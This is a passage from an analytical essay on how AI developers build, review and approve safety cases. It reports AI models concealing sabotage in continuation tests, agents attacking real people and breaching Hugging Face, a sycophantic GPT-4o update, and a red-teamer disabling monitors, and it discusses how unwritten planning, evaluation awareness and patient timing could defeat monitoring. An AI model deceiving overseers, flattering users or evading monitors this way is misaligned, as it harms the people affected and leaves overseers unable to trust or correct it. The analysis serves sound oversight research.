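6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight routes cover the dangers well enough.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low.

Anthropic treats the total risk as the sum of the risks from engineered misalignment (Claim 8), from dangers outside the eight routes (Claim 7), and from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of the eight. It divides the last of these into three kinds and, for each, multiplies the likelihood of the misalignment by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

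| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

The multiplication is sound, but Anthropic uses words instead of numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, "somewhat likely to prevent" means 60%, and the misalignment would certainly lead to catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The second row then gives a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, four times the 0.1% limit in Heron's safety case. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%, which is within the limit. A reader could accept all eight claims and still not know which estimate is closer to Anthropic's view.

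Much of the table depends on Claim 1, which isn't listed there. Anthropic often argues that it has looked for a kind of misalignment and hasn't found it. That is good evidence only if models are bad at hiding misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

### The evidence on covert capabilities

A model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately defeat Anthropic's tests and monitoring. To do this, it might have to reason without writing its thoughts down, keep a plan out of the reasoning it does write, disguise its actions, and choose the few moments when misbehaving would be worthwhile. Anthropic tested its models for these skills and found them poor at them. It rates strong covert capabilities as "unlikely", which is fairly cautious given how many of its other claims depend on this one.

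One limitation Anthropic lists in the section is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Its concern about evaluation awareness probably weakens its argument more, because it gives a reason the evidence could be wrong, which is that models could fool the same tests Anthropic uses to show that they can't.

The argument is only partly circular, because a model is unlikely to become perfect at deception all at once, so testers should see clumsy attempts at concealment before skilled ones. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic reported that previous versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. It judged that the model's ability to deceive was not strong enough to invalidate the evidence. But Anthropic should expect to catch some clumsy attempts both if its models are bad at concealment and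 if it catches only the models that are bad at it.

METR's June 2026 progress report provides better evidence, from a researcher who played the part of the model (METR, 2026). The researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find these monitors very hard to beat.

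This supports Anthropic's conclusion about current models, but it also shows how much that conclusion depends on their inability to plan a complicated deception without writing it down. The monitors work because they can read what the model writes. If a model could do the same planning without writing, the monitors couldn't read its plans, just as they couldn't read the researcher's.

Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed when the model has no ability to hide it. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest of Anthropic's evaluation incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and has since made its monitoring more thorough. Still, Claim 1 covers only the model's inability to hide misbehaviour, and the conclusion "we would have seen it" also requires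 that somebody is looking.

### The evidence on unknown pervasive misalignment

Claim 3 rules out the worst case, in which a model is misaligned across most of what it does and nobody knows. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments and rates the strength of each separately.

Experience with earlier models suggests that this misalignment is "unlikely", because Anthropic trained those models in similar ways and believes it would have noticed severe misalignment in them. The argument's greatest weakness is another stated limitation, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. thezvi expects such a change, because a model that understands what it would lose by getting caught may wait to misbehave until it expects to succeed.

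Anthropic considers pervasive but subtle misalignment "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with deliberately bad training. Researchers have trained models to misbehave pervasively, but the misbehavior was not subtle. Anthropic also doubts that ordinary training would produce misbehavior on that scale, though it says it has been less confident of this since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

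Anthropic also examined how it trained the covered models and judges it "somewhat unlikely" that the training produced unknown pervasive misalignment. For that to happen, a model would have to misbehave after deployment in ways it never had during training. Outsiders can't easily check this argument because it depends on training details that only Anthropic knows.

The alignment assessment, a large set of behavioural tests and other checks, again supports the judgement that the misalignment is "unlikely". The most serious threat to this evidence is evaluation awareness, which Anthropic claims only partly undermines the assessment. thezvi replies that it matters much more in the case Claim 3 is supposed to rule out, because a dangerously misaligned model has the strongest reason to behave well during tests. thezvi also worries that developers who know what the assessment measures will unintentionally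 shape their training to suit it. Claude raised a similar concern when it reviewed the report.

Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is pervasively misaligned. Suppose also that two arguments for "unlikely" each cut those odds by a factor of four, and two for "somewhat unlikely" each cut them by a factor of two. If the arguments are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64. That leaves about a 1.5% chance that the model is pervasively misaligned, which is fair to summarize as "very unlikely."

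But the arguments from earlier models and from the assessment both depend on Anthropic noticing the problem, so both fail if models are good at hiding. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that, and that the two arguments about training would still hold. The chance of misalignment in that case is 20%, and the overall chance rises from 1.5% to about 3.4%. More than half of that risk comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that Anthropic would gain more from better evidence on covert capabilities than from a fifth argument for Claim 3.

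The definition of "pervasive" causes a further problem. A model that misbehaved whenever it was confident that nobody was testing it could misbehave through most of its real work. Because testers would miss this, the misalignment is context-dependent under Anthropic's definition, and Claim 3 could be true of a model that was misaligned nearly everywhere except in tests. The danger falls under Claim 4 instead. Anthropic says it is less confident in that claim and acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

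### From the claims to a rating

For Claim 4, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same four arguments and adds that current models aren't capable enough to succeed at everything a catastrophe would require. For Claim 2, which covers misalignment that staff have already seen, Anthropic argues that the models were trying too hard to complete a task, not pursuing hidden goals. When it published the report, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one of the most relevant cases, an incident with Mythos 5 in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

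Claim 5 relies on small chances of detection adding up over repeated attempts, which helps the developer. Anthropic argues that a model trying to do harm would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would be visible to monitors, and that staff would then catch at least one and act. One of the company's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially harmful actions in the most common coding tools. If it detected half of the harmful actions it checked, it would have a 93% chance of catching a model at least once in 20 attempts, but only a one-in-eight chance of catching a model that tried once.

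Actual coverage is better than this, because another monitor reads all the reasoning from the most common agent software. But thezvi notes that in two of Anthropic's tests, the stage that filters out false alarms also removed most of the true ones. The argument works best against a careless model. A patient model that waits for the right moment to act would need the skill that, according to Claim 1, models lack.

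Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi thinks even this is too confident, because such misalignment would already have escaped notice. Anthropic seems to agree that the defence is weak, since it relies mostly on the misalignment not existing.

Claim 7 is also difficult to support. Anthropic thought carefully about what could go wrong and found eight routes, but listing them doesn't prove that there are no others. The section also excludes honest mistakes and concentrates on harm that a model intends, though a model can corrupt a training run without intending to. thezvi objects that most of the damage around the Hugging Face breach was incidental, done by agents trying to complete an evaluation.

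Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also said that the arguments probably still supported "very low", which is hard to reconcile with Claim 8, that the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the labels mean the same thing throughout, it was never below "low".

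### What outside testing adds

Outsiders can check an argument like this by reading it, attacking the safeguards it relies on, or testing the model themselves. What they learn depends on what the developer lets them see, and their findings can affect a release only if they finish in time.

METR has read the most material. In early 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It examined the version of 11 February and a revised one received on 3 March, and it saw unredacted text and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could improve some parts with more analysis. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 by then, so the review could improve the argument and influence later models but couldn't delay this release.

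A second review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. After seeing some non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. That doesn't mean the risk is high, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version. But readers of a published report may suspect this kind of fault and be unable to confirm it, because they don't know whether the missing support exists inside the company.

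METR had much less access when it reviewed the section with the eight claims. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap between two claims, but they can't discover that a test log contradicts one of them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. The review came out on 20 October, three months after the report's coverage date, when staff had long been using Model 2.

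METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment, covering the month from 16 February, of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concerns rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. The companies were already using these agents, so the assessors could influence how closely the companies watched them but not the decision to start using them. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, when a bad result could still have changed the decision to release it.

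The researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors had weeks to work and access to internal systems, and learned something that no one could have worked out from reading the Risk Report. This is probably the best argument for giving outsiders deep access.

*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, summarises AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI gave the model ordinary research tasks, it did not start sabotaging them. AISI then ran continuation tests, which begin with a record of reasoning and actions already partway towards sabotage, and measured whether the model carried on. Mythos Preview did so at twice the rate of its predecessors, and it usually tried to conceal what it was doing.

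Continuation tests partly get around the 3/n problem. If a model starts to sabotage its work once in a million tasks, testers will almost never see it start. By writing the beginning of the sabotage themselves, they can study what the model does next in a few hundred tests. The results show that Mythos Preview would often try to hide sabotage once it had begun, which makes its skill at hiding more important. They don't show whether the concealment would have fooled Anthropic's monitors. They also don't show how often the model would start sabotage by itself, so the doubled rate doesn't mean that the risk doubled. Anthropic had given the model to its own staff and some customers but not to the general public, so the finding could still affect any decision to widen access.

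Outside tests can also do harm. On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to another letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used fake profiles to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Some rule of this kind is clearly necessary, but testers need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and Anthropic now decides which testers qualify to check its claims this way.

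## Who writes, challenges and approves the documents

METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's Risk Report, but it couldn't stop Anthropic from using the models. People inside a company who find a fault in a safety argument may also be unable to stop a model from moving to its next stage, depending on whose agreement the company needs.

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes the UK AI Security Institute's model of the process. A writer submits the safety case to a red team, whose members attack the argument rather than the AI system. The red team either rejects the case and tells the writer why, or passes it to a decision-maker, who either approves it or returns it with comments.

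Suppose Heron's developer works this way in June. The red team returns the safety case because of the risk from stolen passwords, and the writer submits a new version once engineers have added the second login step. The red team passes it, but the chief executive sends it back because nobody has explained why a 0.1% chance of a billion-dollar attack is acceptable. Each return may delay the release by a week or more, and the sales staff may already have promised customers a date.

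In this model, the red team has a veto, because a case it rejects never reaches the chief executive. Real companies don't always give their reviewers that much power. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are most useful for now in decisions inside companies, though a developer could also send one to an outside red team. They concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. A careful red team would therefore find gaps in every case, so someone has to decide which gaps are tolerable.

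### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the red team is its Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group approves OpenAI's accounts of how a dangerous capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. After reading the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. It can consult outside experts, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs.

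But the group can't hold up, or "filibuster", a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. There are good reasons for one person to decide, since a committee can postpone a difficult choice indefinitely and its members can blame each other afterwards. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without consulting the group. They appoint its chair and its members, who serve for a year at a time, so a member who keeps objecting to launches needs the people who want to launch to reappoint them.

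OpenAI's board of directors has power over the chief executive and can reverse decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI made this an independent board committee in 2024 and gave it the power to delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Directors don't follow the testing every day, so they will probably intervene only if someone tells them about a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many the group never considers.

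OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, requires staff to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. For Heron, one such condition would be that attackers find a cheap way to open new accounts. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

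On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has more power over disclosing safety incidents than over releasing models. Any employee can propose disclosing an incident, and the group decides if people disagree about whether to publish it, according to 日本時事新聞. The group can only recommend delaying a model.

Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. But a warning doesn't have to lead to action. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. They were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models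 could be released on time.

The reporters saw the emails, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from unnamed employees. The emails show that a launch date could outweigh a specific warning that turned out to be well founded. Because they went to executives, they don't show how the Safety Advisory Group would have responded.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for making sure the company follows the policy. Sharing the decision gives the officer more power than an adviser would have, but the officer still works for the chief executive. High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. The trust's members have no financial stake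 in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy may have changed these roles, and it certainly changed what the approvers read. The person who approves a new AI model may now rely partly on a Risk Report that other people accepted months earlier, as with Opus 5.5. In the institute's model, the red team would have to check whether the report's argument still applied.

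*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's rule for models that reach an alert threshold. Each needs a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The rule's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. These councils seem to act as both red team and decision-maker. Because the rule lists them with "such as" and "and/or", an outsider can't tell which council has to agree or what happens if two disagree. That matters because a Google-wide council may be more willing to disappoint DeepMind's researchers than a council of their colleagues.

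### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review a frontier reinforcement learning run's safety documentation before the run continues, and that each of them be able to stop it, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers.

The guidelines also provide for dissent through pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has already gone wrong and write down how it happened. This is easier for a junior engineer than telling a vice president that the plan is unsafe, and it leaves a record. If the two OpenAI employees had put their warning in such a document, anyone approving the tests would have had the warning in front of them.

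Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a training run should answer for both its safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. OpenAI hopes that training teams will then push for safety themselves. This could work, but managers could also improve their reviews by underreporting incidents, so the audits and internal transparency that the guidelines call for are also needed.

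The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes manual and automated checks of the training tasks, penalties for models that exploit flaws in them, and limits on evaluation awareness that would block a run if exceeded. The automated graders that score a model's work shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers should use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox, and they should store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

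Monitoring software should alert a person on call, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output was used, such as in another model's training data, so that they can undo the effects. After an incident, they should find the cause, escalate according to severity and publish what happened. thezvi wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is still evidence of how the model behaves.

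The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that OpenAI excluded internal and external deployment from them. So the head of safety could veto a training run but have no such veto over the company's decision to sell the resulting model.

OpenAI said in September that it had begun to put the recommendations into practice and expected to keep changing them. By November it had reported introducing safety cases and stricter requirements for evidence of alignment. These statements don't establish that all three leaders now have a working veto or that a bad safety case has hurt anyone's performance review, and outsiders would find either hard to check.

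Giving several people a veto adds protection only if they notice different things. Suppose each of the three leaders has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If their judgements are independent, all three miss it one time in eight. If they read the same summary and have the same blind spots, all three miss it half the time.

Vetoes also stop acceptable runs. If each leader independently blocks 10% of acceptable runs by mistake, together they block 27%. thezvi would like many more veto points and suggests adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. With six independent vetoes, fewer than 2% of serious flaws would get through, but the company would block 47% of its acceptable runs. Most of these would presumably go ahead later with better evidence, but an impatient company might start choosing veto-holders who seldom object.

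### Where the safety staff work

The head of safety can't veto a run over a problem nobody has reported. Whether they hear about a problem in time depends partly on where the safety staff work.

Safety engineers inside a research team hear about a new training method when someone first suggests it. They know which test results to distrust, and they can ask for changes while those are still easy to make. At Heron's developer, such an engineer might have persuaded the team to remove malicious code from the training data. A separate reviewer who first saw Heron in June could ask for a tighter classifier, but changing the data would require training the model again.

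But the engineer's manager probably wants the run to succeed. After six months on the project, the engineer may want that too, and may struggle to judge a design they helped create. A separate review team has less to lose by objecting, but it knows less about the work and depends on the researchers to explain what they did.

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and divided its preparedness work, which deals with catastrophic risks, among several teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In a more controversial change, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

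OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that different people now lead these subjects. Constantin objected that no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI could reasonably reply that Jain has it, if she has enough time and staff to look for problems that involve more than one subject. If Heron's developer divided the work this way, its biology lead and its cyber lead might each rely on the identity checks and assume the other had tested them.

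The reporting line above the safety teams also matters. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post on the commentary blog aidatumpoint, describes a reorganisation at OpenAI that merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. The post is weak evidence by itself, but if its account is right, a safety objection reaches the executive in charge of research before it reaches the chief executive. In the memo announcing the change, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter.

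A manager with authority over both groups can also make researchers stop. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back training runs that didn't meet its new requirements, and Glaese said that staff had to bring them up to standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". But this was just after a very public failure, when stopping was easiest to justify, so a quiet month with a launch approaching would be a better test of the arrangement.

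Research on machine learning teams offers only limited help with this choice. In interviews, practitioners have named documentation as a major problem, but that doesn't show which structure leads to safer decisions. The argument for using both structures is still fairly strong. Safety engineers in the research team know the system, so they can write the case, and people who didn't help build the system can challenge the case. A small company without enough specialists for two groups could use an outside red team.

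### What companies promise about oversight

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

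A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each governance criterion would have scored 75% for governance. The gap between such a composite score and the median was wider for governance than for any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, companies could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

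Few of the frameworks provided for independent checks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three other companies got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees outside a project check whether its managers followed the rules. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and they used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps, including pausing development.

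These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. A company with excellent auditors would score zero if its framework never mentioned them, and one whose risk officer never objected to anything could still score well. The ratings also predate the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. They are better evidence that outsiders had few commitments to hold companies to in 2025 than that nobody inside the companies was checking.

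### How a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. For decades, the design had contained a flaw that could let fuel reach a very hot air duct. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful one would have revealed the danger.

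The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft involved all three roles in the institute's model. The defence company BAE Systems wrote it, another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, and a team at the Ministry of Defence accepted it. But the people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for over 30 years, and when everyone already believes the conclusion, they end up just filling in the document.

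When BAE presented the job to the ministry as finished, it didn't make clear that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team managed the project badly and failed to question what it received. The signatures made the case look much stronger than it was, because each one implied that someone had checked the work.

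Reviewers could assume a new AI model is safe because the last four were fine, just as they might assume an aircraft is safe after 30 years of safe flights. Experience with earlier models is evidence, and Anthropic uses it openly in its argument about misalignment. It becomes a problem when reviewers treat it as proof that the new model is safe and check only that every section of the document has some text in it.

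A red team that never rejects a safety case is a warning sign. Suppose Heron's developer has approved 20 safety cases in a row without returning any. If one case in five has a serious fault, the chance that all 20 were sound is about 1%. Directors should ask how often a safety case has led the developer to change a system or delay a launch, because they can't learn this from a complete set of signatures.

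Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system, with no more documentation than necessary. Software has since made it very easy to produce long, confusing documents without knowing the system.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

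A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. In their 2026 work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable. Companies are under pressure to decide faster, which reduces scrutiny, and people can now use AI to write documents that look coherent even if no human understands them. A model could write Heron's safety case in a few minutes, and the chief executive could ask another model for a one-page summary. Both documents might read well even though the evidence came from the wrong checkpoint.

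Their remedy adds two documents to the safety case. In one, the Understanding Basis, the company argues that its understanding is good enough for the decision. The company has to show that the argument is coherent and rests on evidence, and that the simplifications are true enough. It also has to explain any conflict between the case and what is known elsewhere.

In the Personal Understanding Statement, the person making a decision claims to understand enough to make that particular decision. They support the claim by showing that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the relevant material. They may rely on experts for some parts if they have good reason to trust those experts. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Even a vague feeling of unease belongs in the statement, because it may lead someone to a defeater.

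The statement covers four subjects. For Heron's chief executive, the tests might look like this:

| Subject | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | Explain why a 1% chance per request becomes about 3% per account |
| System and setting | Predict what changes if a customer connects Heron to its payment system |
| Decision | Say what evidence would make you withdraw Heron, and who would suffer if you were wrong |
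| How the company framed the decision | Challenge the choice between selling now and never selling, and suggest a limited release |

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They started from Google DeepMind's scheming case and role-played the people involved. They withdrew an inherited justification for relying on oversight. They also found three difficulties with a claim that the company could take the agent out of use in time. Staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the claim was still supposed to hold, and its code might already be in robots that customers had bought, which switching off the agent would not affect.

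This suggests that asking what people understand can improve the system as well as the paperwork. But the researchers were trying out their own method on an invented company, and they haven't yet found out whether their tests for the decision-maker are practical or can distinguish real understanding from a good performance. An AI could also write the Personal Understanding Statement, and then nobody at the company would understand that document either. An hour of questions from the red team, answered without notes, would be harder to fake. A chief executive who passed could still take a reckless risk, so the test can't replace a veto.

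### Outside and AI reviewers

Outside reviewers don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, but their findings can come too late to affect a decision, as those from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports did. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by working closely enough with a company to question staff and examine evidence before it decides.

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI was still finalising the contracts four weeks later, and it signed agreements with four assessors in November. Access alone doesn't let an assessor stop a release, but it means leaders may later have to explain why they went ahead despite an objection they had heard in time.

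Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied dismissing them for raising concerns.

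The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors in November. The three also warned that their colleagues would be afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who isn't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less. Companies that invite assessors in should give staff written rules about what they can share, and the rules should let them pass on bad news.

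Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could set common rules on some questions that each company now decides for itself, such as whether the company may remove parts of a critical review before publication. The body's independence would depend on how much control the founding companies kept.

AI models have also started to review the documents. Claude's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report raised the same concern as a human critic about training to suit the alignment assessment, so it could find at least one relevant weakness. An AI reviewer can read every page and check each number against a log, which a busy executive won't do.

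But Claude was reviewing its own developer's report about Claude models. If those models were misaligned, a reviewer from the same family might share the problem or have a reason to hide it. Even a well-behaved reviewer might have picked up its developer's assumptions in training. Its criticisms are therefore much more useful than its approval. People can check a criticism themselves, but to rely on approval they have to trust that the model looked properly and reported everything it found.

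A developer could test part of this by putting ten known errors into copies of Heron's safety case, such as a wrong checkpoint number or a missing assumption, and counting how many the AI reviewer finds. If it finds nine, the developer has some reason to use it for errors of that kind. The test would show much less about mistakes nobody thought to plant, and almost nothing about faults the reviewer detected but concealed.

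## Four release decisions and what the documents did in them

The public record of four release decisions by Google and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 is detailed enough to compare what each company knew before release, what it had written down, and whether those documents affected what it did.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users outside the company on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits. The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model.

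According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google explained that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the "experimental" stage, and it keeps some of its safety findings for a separate audit. This makes some sense, because Google replaced the March version in early May, and a long report on a version that lasts six weeks is soon out of date.

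Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports critics' reply that the missing document still appeared to break the commitments Google had made at the White House in 2023 and a voluntary code of conduct from October of that year. The "experimental" label is also a poor guide to risk, because a model can give the same dangerous answer whether its developer calls it experimental or finished, and the number of people who can ask for that answer depends on access.

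Google's use of the labels was confusing. The 16 April version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) called the model a "preview". Google revised the card after the new version appeared in May. A footnote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* explains that the model previously called "Preview" was now "Experimental (03-25)". The March model had therefore gone from experimental to preview and back to experimental, though the last change was only to its name.

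The April card didn't satisfy critics either. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google had promised a fuller report, but only once the 2.5 series was generally available, though a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 27 June, 94 days after the first release, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) listed the model as generally available and referred readers to the technical report for more detail.

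In August, British lawmakers were still complaining about the delay. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AISI. That may well be true, but the lawmakers' complaint was that the company hadn't published the results until three weeks after people started using the model.

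Google released the model on 25 March and published its model card three weeks later. Customers who adopted the model before the card appeared couldn't know which tests Google had finished by the release date or who had approved the release. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped its review, since a model card is meant to follow one. An internal document may have influenced the release decision, but there is no public evidence of one.

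OpenAI also relied on a label when it published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The company had said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on programming tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). In both cases the company chose the label that determined whether the public got a safety document on the day of release.

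### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the older version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

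OpenAI published a second, much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

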